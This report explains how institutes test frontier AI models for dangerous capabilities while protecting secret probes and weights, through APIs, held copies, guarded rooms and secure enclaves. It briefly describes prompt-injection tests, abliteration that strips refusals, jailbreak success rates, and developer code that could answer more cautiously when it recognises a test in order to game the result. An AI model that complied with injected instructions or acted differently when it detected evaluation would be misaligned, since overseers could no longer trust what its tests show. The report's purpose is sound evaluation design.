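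Epoch AI planned a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, for a harder set of problems, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 used for testing, with solutions, while Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. But the models had no API at first, so Epoch AI also ran the test through their ordinary web apps, whose operators could read the withheld questions.

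Keeping the solutions secret still helps when the problems are this hard. GPT-5 Pro solved only eight of the 48 problems across two runs, so a developer could not simply have its model write the missing answers. Keeping the answers secret does not protect a safety probe in this way, because the developer knows that the desired answer is usually a refusal and can write one in seconds.

### Ordinary accounts and mixed traffic

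The institute could also hide its testing by using the ordinary customer accounts described earlier or by scattering its probes among many everyday requests.

The company still receives the text of each probe, and hiding the tester's identity rules out some other protections. The company has to know who a customer is before it can approve zero data retention, so it logs an anonymous tester's probes as usual. The tester also cannot negotiate a weight commitment. Jacovi and colleagues observe that an operator may not know that the data it receives belongs to a test, so even a company acting in good faith would not know to keep the probes out of its training data.

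Questions on dangerous subjects are easy to detect, even among many other requests. When the testing company Vals AI ran its benchmarks on Claude Fable 5, the service refused nearly 100% of the questions on biology and cybersecurity. On a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 retried the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. An institute with an ordinary account would learn what the public can get from the service, which is useful, but not what the model could do without the filters.

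Testers cannot hide from the company before a model is released, because the company knows everyone who has access and there is no customer traffic for their probes to blend into. Any agreement that requires testing before deployment would face this problem.

### Checking for a leak with matched twins

The institute can't see what happens to its probes, but it can look for the effects. Suppose it writes 400 new probes in 200 matched pairs. The two probes in a pair test the same fault at the same difficulty, with different wording and details. For each pair, the institute tosses a coin to decide which probe to send to the company, and keeps the other on a computer that is not connected to the internet. When the company releases a new model, the institute runs all 400 probes on it. A pass means that the model gave no dangerous help.

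If the company has not used the probes it saw, the two groups should do about equally well, because chance alone decided which probes went out. If it has trained on them, the model should pass more of the old probes than of the twins. The usual statistic for comparing two pass rates is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the pass rates on the sent probes and the twins, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of each, and $\bar{p}$ is the pass rate over all of them together. With pass rates of 80% and 70%, $\bar{p}$ is 0.75, the denominator is about 0.043, and $z$ is about 2.3.

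| Passed, sent probes | Passed, withheld twins | $z$ | Chance of a gap at least this large without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 of 200 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 2.3 | about 1% |
| 150 of 200 (75%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.1 | about 13% |

A gap of ten points is fairly good evidence that the probes leaked, but a gap of five points could easily be due to chance. The institute would need roughly 600 pairs before an observed gap of five points reached the conventional threshold of 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, it would need about 1,250 pairs.

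Small holdout sets provide much weaker evidence. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, OpenAI had access to 28 problems but not the other 20. If a model solved seven of the 28 and one of the 20, the pass rates would be 25% and 5%. Despite this large gap, $z$ would be only about 1.8.

The institute can make the test more sensitive without adding probes by comparing each probe with its own twin. Suppose that, in the 80% and 70% case, the model passed only the sent probe in 30 pairs, passed only the twin in 10, and passed or failed both in the other 160. Then $z$ is $(30-10)/\sqrt{30+10}$, or about 3.2. The more similar each twin is to its probe, the fewer pairs will have different results by chance. But if they are too similar, training on the sent probe also teaches the model to pass the twin, and the gap disappears.

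A gap does not show who was at fault, since the probes could have reached the training data by accident or through a third party. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If the institute used $z = 2.3$ as its threshold and ran ten such checks on honest companies, it would have about a one in ten chance of wrongly accusing at least one of them. Between rival states, a gap like this would justify asking questions and writing new probes, but it would hardly justify sanctions.

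A company can defeat the check by training on the whole category. If it writes thousands of probes similar to the 200 it received and trains on them, the new model will do better on both the sent probes and their twins. Both pass rates might rise to 80%, giving a $z$ of zero, even if the model still fails when someone asks for the same help in an unfamiliar way.

Something like this may have happened with puzzle games, though the evidence is thin. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Claude Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with those on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar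 way. Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the genre, but the test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning. To catch training on a category, the institute would need different authors to write a test of the same fault in a different format, and even then it might not be able to tell narrow training from uneven progress.

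The check also exposes the twins, because the company can read any probe the institute runs through its service. After one check, all 400 probes are compromised. The institute could ration the twins by sending 50 with each new model. But if the pass rates are 80% on the 200 old probes and 70% on the twins, using 50 twins instead of 200 lowers $z$ from 2.3 to about 1.5, which is too weak to support an accusation.

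## Running the test on a copy held by the verifier

A verifier with its own copy of the model can run all 300 probes without sending any to the tested party. Because the verifier operates the model, it keeps the query log and can reuse the probes on the next model. The tested party takes on the risk instead, because it has to hand over the weights. Developers of open-weight models have already released theirs, and most of the practical experience comes from testing those models.

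### From download to deletion

1. Obtain the weights. The institute downloads an open-weight model from a public website, or receives a closed one on a disk. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 takes up about 753 GB in its compact form. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in about an hour and 40 minutes.

2. Check them. The institute computes a hash of the files and compares it with one that the developer supplied earlier. If the developer made a weight commitment, the institute needs only the random number $r$ to check it, and no inspector. It should also look for software in the package, because code written by the tested party could send the probes home. A file format that holds only numbers reduces this risk, and so does a machine with no internet connection.

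3. Serve them. This means loading the weights into the memory of AI chips and running software that passes inputs to the model. Settings such as the randomness of the answers and the amount of reasoning affect the results, so the institute starts from the developer's recommendations.

4. Reproduce known scores. The institute runs a public test for which the developer has published a result. A much lower score suggests a mistake in the setup.

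5. Run the probes, and record and grade the answers. If a probe is a task environment in which the model operates a computer, the institute has to close that environment off. A model with internet access could carry parts of the probe to other people's servers.

6. Delete or return the copy. Nobody needs to do this with open weights. With a closed model, the company now has the problem that the institute had with the query log, since it cannot confirm from outside that no second copy exists. A 753 GB file is far bigger than 300 questions, but it still fits on a portable disk.

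### CAISI's tests of two Chinese models

CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, rather than using Z.ai's service or another company that hosts the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published it online on 17 July (NIST, 2026).

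Several of the tests were private. Besides the programming test PortBench, CAISI used HijackEval, which hides malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether the model obeys them. It also used 30 openly malicious requests about hacking and a set of sensitive questions about biology. These are the closest published equivalent to the 300 probes in the example. GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests, but it answered the biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards.

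CAISI's only explanation for testing the American models, but not the Chinese ones, through APIs is that the Chinese models are available as open weights. It does not say that it avoided Z.ai's service to keep its tests secret, although avoiding it did keep the biology questions from reaching Z.ai. An API was probably the only practical way to test the closed American models, and the same questions reached machines outside CAISI's control when CAISI put them to GPT-5.5 and Claude models.

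The American developers also seem to have given CAISI more help than an ordinary customer could expect, since it ran the capability tests on versions of their models with the surrounding filters switched off.

Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had published a similar evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, also run on cloud chips it chose. CAISI fixed its list of nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. Two of the nine, PortBench and the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, were not public.

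| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | non-public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

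To combine such results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ solves task $j$, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. After rescaling, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and Opus 4.6 had 999. A difference of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three, so on a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about a quarter of the time.

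### Why the developers' scores were higher

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

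The Chinese developers may have trained on the public tests, but the scores don't show it. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have seen, and by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. (CAISI estimated the 14-point gap from a subset of the tasks.) A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek reported results on subjects where its model does well, and CAISI also tested subjects where it does not.

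The figures for GLM-5.2 are no more conclusive. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19.0 points on the private PortBench and by 11.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. An unfair advantage on the public test should make the private gap wider, and it is 7.2 points wider. But the combined standard error of the four scores is about 6.5 points, so chance could easily account for the difference. The two tests also measure different skills on different scales.

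Test conditions also affect scores. CAISI tends to report lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators do, and it attributes the difference to its instructions to the model, software tools and limits on computation. In the mathematics tests, leaving out a short prompt recommended by Z.ai lowered GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%. A verifier that runs its own copy has to choose all these conditions itself, and the developer can blame any bad result on those choices.

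That is why verifiers reproduce known scores. CAISI matched Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and on a mathematics test, AIME 2026. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reports doing this only with GPQA-Diamond. These checks would catch a serious fault, but CAISI's own GPQA score for GLM-5.2 had a standard error of 2.0 points, so a fault that lowered the score by three points could go unnoticed. GPQA also consists of single questions, and a server could handle those perfectly but still mishandle a programming task with hundreds of steps.

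### Matching the copy to the deployed model

The original version of GLM-5.2 stores each weight in 16 bits. Z.ai also made an FP8 version with the weights rounded to 8 bits, which halves the memory and may slightly change the answers. CAISI ran the FP8 version because it "seems to be" the one that Z.ai uses for its own customers. CAISI based this on a listing at OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, rather than on anything Z.ai had certified.

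A hash can prove that the institute received the weights the company committed to, but not that the company's customers use the same ones. To check this, the institute could put 1,000 harmless questions to both the copy and the public service and compare the results. It loses nothing if the company logs these questions. If both versions answer about 80% correctly, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than 3.5 percentage points, so a bigger gap would suggest that the models or their settings differ. However, a company could change only how its service handles dangerous subjects, and harmless questions would not reveal that.

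A bigger difference is that many services filter requests and answers with separate programs, which are not included with the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds that a developer can monitor and ban users only while it controls access to the model. CAISI tested the Chinese models without added filters, as someone running them at home would, and warned that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

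Suppose the copy gives dangerous help on 60 of the institute's 300 probes, but the company's filters would stop 57 of those answers. The 60 measure what someone could get from the weights if they stole them or the company published them. The remaining 3 measure what a customer can get today. An agreement not to "deploy" a dangerous model has to specify which number counts. If it is the number for customers, the institute needs the filters as well as the weights, or it has to send its probes to the live service after all.

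### When the weights come late

Even developers who publish their weights may offer the model as a service first. The developers of two Chinese models did this in the summer of 2026, so for a time testers could use those models only as a service.

| Model | Released | Weights public | Official assessment published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | 17 July |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | planned by 27 July | 23 July |
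| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | about two weeks later | 17 September |

Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights of its model Kimi K3 when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared. The two institutes write that they ran only a selective set of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup," but they don't describe the setup or say who hosted the model. They must have either used someone's service or had early access to the weights. If they used a service, its operator could have read their tests. That would be a good reason to hold some back, but the institutes don't say it was theirs.

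The shorter list made the results less certain. The institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark, ExploitBench, in which a model must build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench is public, so Moonshot would have learned little from a log of it. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month, and the institutes do not explain the change, so small differences on this test warrant some caution.

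They also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. A test like this exposes more than a question does, because whoever operates the model can see each command it sends and what the network returns, over a run of up to 100 million tokens. An operator that kept the transcripts of ten attempts could reconstruct much of the network and practise on it.

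UK AISI planned to wait until K3's weights were public and then give it the same tests it had used on other open-weight models. It had tested those models without using the developers' own services, which kept its tasks from the developers, though not necessarily from other hosting companies. Its usual set includes 70 shorter hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Waiting a few weeks to run the tests on safer machines does little harm if the model is weak, but a dangerous model would already be in use by then.

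Z.ai deliberately delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. NIST dates the model's release to 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two more weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model under supervision. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

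During those two weeks, an outside verifier could test only the service, and a verifier without approval might not have reached the functions that mattered most. Testing a copy of the older GLM-5.2 instead would have badly underestimated the new model's hacking skills. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two models share a base and that all the new model's gains come from later training.

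Once the weights were released, people could use the model without the service's restrictions. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, about five weeks after the service opened and three weeks after the weights were released. An agreement that requires testing before deployment would have to give the verifier its copy before the service opens or the weights are released.

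### The hardware

The institute needs enough chip memory to hold the whole model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters. The model uses only 40 billion of them for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be ready. At one byte each, they need

$$753 \times 10^9 \times 1 \text{ byte} = 753 \text{ GB}$$

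Nvidia's H200 chip, one of the types that CAISI used, has 141 GB of memory. A standard server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, which leaves 375 GB after the model's weights are loaded for the text in progress and intermediate results. The 16-bit version would take 1,506 GB and require a second server.

Kimi K3 is much larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters (Park 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H200 chips, so the institute would need three servers. Rounding each weight to half a byte would reduce this to two servers, but the institute might then be testing a slightly different model from the one in use.

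The institute would not need these machines for long. DeepLearning.AI's article lists a speed of 103 tokens per second for GLM-5.2. At that speed, 300 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take a little over an hour and a half, even one at a time. Long tasks cost more. UK AISI estimates that one 100-million-token attack on its simulated network would cost about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, though its own costs may have been different. None of this is a serious obstacle for a national institute, but persuading the owner of a closed model to hand it over would be difficult.

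### What a thief gains

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for it, and the developer cannot watch for misuse or close the thief's account. No update or court order can reach a copy on a private server. The thief can also quickly remove safeguards built into the model. CAISI notes that a method called abliteration can strip out a model's tendency to refuse by altering the weights directly. The thief can also study the model's design, train it further, and search its internals for weaknesses that they might be able to exploit in the original.

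RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels for organizations that hold weights, based on which attackers they can keep out. The first three cover amateurs, opportunistic professionals, and criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand the routine operations of the most capable state hackers, and Level 5 their top-priority operations. RAND's main recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored machines, give fewer people access, and limit the channels through which data can leave.

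An institute that receives a copy of the weights should protect them at least as well as the developer does, or thieves will target the institute instead. This standard makes sense for an auditor that the developer trusts, but it does not help a company that fears the institute's own government, because even a perfect Level 5 facility only protects the weights from outsiders.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) worked with 39 experts to collect examples of these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a project that Google supported. Their closest precedent for a copy held by outsiders is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave it to approved external researchers in February 2023, with few technical limits on what they could do with the files, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another case, US prosecutors charged a former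 Google employee with stealing information about the chips and software that the company uses to train AI. The public details do not show whether anyone rebuilt a model from that information.

The other way to copy a model's abilities is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, without access to its weights. In 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated queries, which would be misuse of the API rather than a break-in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. None of this proves how either model was made. Hurel and colleagues stress that companies disclose few incidents of any kind, so the small number of known thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare.

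Developers therefore have reasons to refuse, and the rules leave them room to do so. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to a model's internal components where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient.

### A disk, a sealed machine or a guarded room

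If the company agreed to hand over a closed model, it could do so in ways that expose it to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Main risk to the probes | Main risk to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disk handed to the institute | Malicious code in the package | The institute keeps a copy |
| Sealed machine in the institute's country | A hidden recorder or transmitter | The institute opens the machine |
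| Guarded room at the company | Cameras, or tampering with the equipment | Someone smuggles data out |

If the company hands over the weights on a disk, the institute works as CAISI does, and its probes are about as safe. The company gets only the institute's promise to delete the files. The company could make tiny changes to the weights beforehand so that a leaked copy could be traced to the institute, but this would help only if the copy surfaced and wouldn't expose a government that used the model secretly.

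A sealed machine gives the company more protection. The company builds a server, loads the encrypted weights onto it, fits the case with sensors that wipe the memory if anyone opens it, and sends the server to the institute. The institute types in its probes and reads the answers on the server, which has no network connection. Because the institute may have weeks alone with the server and a national laboratory's equipment, the seals have to withstand every attack the institute's engineers can think of.

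The institute has reason to worry too, since the company could have hidden a radio transmitter in the server, or a chip that stores every probe. The institute therefore can't return the server after the test, and the company can't leave it there because it contains the weights. The two sides would have to jointly destroy the server's memory and storage, and the institute would still have to search for a transmitter before running the first probe.

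In the third arrangement, the institute's staff take the probes to a guarded room on the company's premises. The weights never leave the building, but whether the probes stay secret depends on whose machine is in the room. If it is the company's, the arrangement resembles testing through the company's service, except that the staff can see that no cable leads outside. They still cannot tell whether the machine is recording the probes.

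The institute could instead bring its own server. The company would load the weights onto it inside the room and make sure the server never left. The institute would then control the machine that processes its probes, while the company would control what leaves the room. Between rival states, this seems fairer than the other arrangements because each side guards what it cares about. But the company will want to inspect the server before loading the weights, and could use the inspection to plant something in it. Hidden cameras could also record the screens. At the end, the two sides would again have to destroy the storage.

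Each of these arrangements requires at least one distrustful party to place some trust in the hardware. A data centre that both sides had inspected would have the same problem on a larger scale.

### How much can leave in the answers

The company can lock up the server, but the institute still needs to take something home. Suppose that it leaves with the full text of the model's answers. Its software could, in principle, hide pieces of the weights in them, for example by choosing between two equally good words to signal a 0 or a 1. The company may not be able to spot such a code, but it can calculate how much any code could carry:

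$$B = N \times L \times \log_2 V$$

$B$ is the maximum number of bits, $N$ is the number of answers, $L$ is the number of tokens in each, and $V$ is the number of different tokens to choose from. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. For 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens,

$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 17 = 34{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits} = 4.25 \text{ MB}$$

At that rate, smuggling out 753 GB would take about 177,000 such tests, or about 89,000 if the weights were rounded to half a byte each. This limit holds for any encoding, because there are only so many different texts of a given length. The company only has to count the tokens and make sure that no other data leaves by radio, on a disk or in someone's pocket.

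The limit is much looser if the institute wants more than text. Some evaluators ask for the probability that the model gave to every possible next token. At two bytes per probability and 131,072 possible tokens, the same 1,000 answers would come with about 524 GB of probabilities, more than half the size of the weights. Long tasks also raise the limit. Ten runs on UK AISI's simulated network could produce a billion tokens, or about 2.1 GB if the institute took away complete transcripts. Some secrets, such as a description of the model's design or its training recipe, are small enough to fit easily into 4.25 MB.

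The calculation does not cover distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers instead of trying to rebuild the original model's weights. The rival's model has already been trained on the language and most of the facts, so the answers need to supply only what it lacks. Two million tokens are a tiny fraction of the 753 GB, but they are more than the roughly 1.4 million tokens in the MATH test set from the contamination experiment. That could be enough to train a capable model in a narrow skill, such as a particular way of solving laboratory problems.

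If the company already sells access to the model, the test adds little to this danger, because the rival can buy far more answers as a customer. The test adds more danger if the model is unreleased or has no filters, because its answers may contain skills that no customer can buy. In a weapons test, the most informative answers are also the most dangerous ones to take away from the test.

The company could insist that the institute grade the answers inside the room and leave with only a pass or fail for each probe. The 300 results would then total 300 bits, too little to teach a model anything useful. But the institute could not regrade an answer if it later found a mistake in its method, and it would have no answers to show if the company disputed the result.

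## Running the test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets the institute and the company run the test on a machine whose owner can read neither the company's weights nor the institute's 300 probes. Each side sends its own material into the enclave. On today's servers, an enclave is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on part of a physical server. Intel and AMD make processors that encrypt the virtual machine's memory, and some of Nvidia's AI chips can work as part of the virtual machine.

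### From startup to shutdown

A test in an enclave goes through eight steps, most of which Trask and colleagues describe in their paper on double-blind evaluation:

1. The chip maker fixes secret numbers in each processor during manufacture. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine processor, as long as the secret numbers have not leaked.

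2. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The AI chip blocks outside access to its own memory and encrypts its traffic with the processor.

3. The machine measures its software. This means computing a hash of each layer as it loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the test.

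4. The institute and the company each send the enclave a fresh random number and ask for an attestation. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created.

5. Each side checks the report on its own computer. If the signature, the random number or any measurement is wrong, it sends nothing.

6. The company encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and the institute does the same with its probes. Both also submit program code, which runs only after both have approved it.

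7. The enclave puts the probes to the model and releases the agreed output to the agreed recipient. This could be all 300 answers, or only the number of answers that gave dangerous help.

8. The enclave shuts down and the processor destroys the memory key.

The party that rented the machine can turn it off at any time, but has no other privilege.

The measurements form a chain, because each layer measures the next before handing over control. If $L_i$ is the $i$th layer of software and $H$ is a hash function, a typical rule is

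$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}, L_i)$$

The final value, $m$, changes if anyone alters any layer. The attestation is a signature on three things:

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m, n, K)$$

Here $k$ is the processor's signing key, $n$ is the random number and $K$ is the enclave's public key. Without $n$, a dishonest operator could save a report, alter the software and then show the old report. Without $K$, the operator could show the institute a report from an honest enclave and collect the probes on a different machine.

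The institute also needs to know which software produces the value $m$, so the developers publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file (a reproducible build). The institute, or someone it trusts, can then build the software and compare the measurements. The lowest layers, inside the processor, are closed, so both sides have to trust the chip maker for those. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use them to target one victim.

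The AI chip needs its own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with Nvidia's chips. The checking software sends the chip a random number, receives a signed report and compares its measurements with Nvidia's reference values. It also checks with Nvidia whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Attesting a processor and one H200 chip took about 1.2 seconds on average, but the test system was a pre-production model and skipped some of the checks.

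An enclave also makes a weight commitment easier to check. When testing through an API, the institute needed an inspector to recompute the string $c$ from the company's weights later. Software in the enclave can do this just before the test and stop if the result doesn't match $c$. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that also signs a single statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions, so nobody can attach the score to another model. Customers could later check that they are using the tested model, but only if the company also runs its public service in enclaves.

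### Why a private cloud is not yet a double-blind test

Cloud companies offer enclaves mainly to customers who want to hide data from the cloud company. Such a customer chooses all the software and has no second party to worry about. Even then, if an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the program, the signed report would no longer describe what was running. The enclave's operating system must therefore have remote login, the keyboard and the screen disabled.

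Schambach and colleagues describe a gap of this kind in Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs in the cloud. A Kubernetes administrator can open a session with full rights inside a protected virtual machine. They address this by releasing the decryption keys only to the attested program and disabling the functions that copy its memory.

Two parties with simple secrets can agree on the whole program in advance. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could both read a short program that compares two numbers, announces who is richer and deletes everything else. Once the attestation showed that the enclave was running this program, they could safely enter their bank balances.

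Neither the institute nor the company can read the whole program, because the code that runs the model reveals the model's design and the institute's code may reveal how it grades. If the company's hidden code copied every probe to an outside server, the attestation would still be valid, since the enclave would be running exactly the code the company had submitted.

Trask and colleagues propose that each side show most of its code and black out the rest. Software in the enclave then checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none can send data out of the enclave or write it where it could leak. The institute can't see how the company combines the operations, but it knows that the hidden code can't export the probes. The same check protects the company's weights from the institute's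 hidden code.

Schnabl and colleagues instead run both sides' code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the system and outputs only one total score. The two sides don't have to read as much of each other's code, but they depend more on the sandbox having no security flaws.

Neither method controls what the secret code does inside the enclave. The institute's code runs next to the weights, so the company should limit the output, as it would in the guarded room. The company's code runs next to the probes and could give a more cautious answer whenever it recognised a question about weapons, which would make the result wrong even though no probe had leaked.

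### The company's servers or a third party's

The company could run its ordinary service inside enclaves on its own servers, which is called confidential inference. The institute would encrypt its probes for an attested enclave and otherwise use the service like any customer. Google's Private AI Compute is one such system, and it runs Gemini models on Google-designed chips.

Confidential inference would let the institute test the same model and filters that customers use. The operator could not pick out the probes by reading them, and the weights would stay on the company's premises. But the company would have written the software and control the building, and Google also designed its own AI chips. Google says that an outside auditor has validated the design of the first release of Private AI Compute, and that more ways to check it independently will follow.

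NCC Group (2025), the security firm that carried out that audit, used ten consultants and 100 person-days. The review covered the system's architecture, encrypted channels and Google's specialised AI hardware. It excluded the confidential computing platform that uses AMD's processors, so anyone relying on the review would need separate assurance about that platform.

The other option is a joint enclave on a third party's machine, where the company brings the model and the institute brings the probes. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a partial precedent, since it now also runs on Google's servers. According to Google Cloud, this version uses Intel processors, Nvidia chips and open-source software that the two companies developed together. The precedent is only partial because Apple protects its customers' data from another company's cloud but does not have to share the enclave with an adversary.

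| | Confidential inference at the company | Joint enclave at a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the building | The tested party | A cloud company |
| Where the weights go | They stay with the company | Into the enclave, encrypted |
| Which model the institute tests | The one that serves customers | The one that the company brings |
| Main danger to the probes | The company's own servers and software | The company's hidden code |
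| Main danger to the weights | Little beyond ordinary customer access | The institute's hidden code, or a broken enclave |

A joint enclave therefore needs a further check that the company has supplied the model it deploys. The institute could compare the enclave model with the deployed one on harmless questions, but this comparison would have the same blind spot as it does for a verifier-held copy.

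### The 2024 trial with public data

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried out a joint enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this as the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. The trial used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's private questions.

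The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 chip. Anthropic and the institute each set up a separate group of servers to hold its real material and an invented substitute in the same format. A researcher could use the substitutes to write and try out the test program without seeing the real model or questions. Both organisations received the program, along with rules about its inputs, outputs and running conditions.

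Each side then reviewed and signed the code through PySyft, OpenMined's software for running approved programs on other people's data. Microsoft's and Nvidia's services checked the attestation, though the participants could have used another service they trusted. The real material then went to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and only the researcher who started the test received the result. The published account gives the time each stage took, but no score for GPT-2.

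The trial showed that the two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. Both could read all the code and see the model's design, so the trial did not show that they could do this with secret code. OpenMined was still working on a way to hide the design.

### The 2026 pilots with secret probes

Two years later, Google DeepMind put a private model into an enclave, where AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with unpublished probes. Google announced the pilots on 27 August 2026. Bucknall and colleagues had argued the year before that existing methods protected evaluators' secrets especially poorly, and the pilots were an attempt to fix that.

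The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* lists a preview from June 2025, 14 months before the announcement, so Google had less to lose from a leak than it would have with its latest model.

AVERI's probes came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half for public practice and half for the private official test. For the pilot, AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

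The paper by Trask and colleagues describes the hardware and grading for AVERI's test. The enclave ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 chip. The chip has 80 GB of memory, about a tenth of what the weights of GLM-5.2 take up. Google's software for running the model communicated with the rest of the system through a local channel between programs, and PySyft managed the submission and approval of each side's material.

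AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test and decrypted the answers afterward for its own staff to grade. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, and neither evaluator could see the weights. Google would therefore have to rely on the evaluators to report any faults they found.

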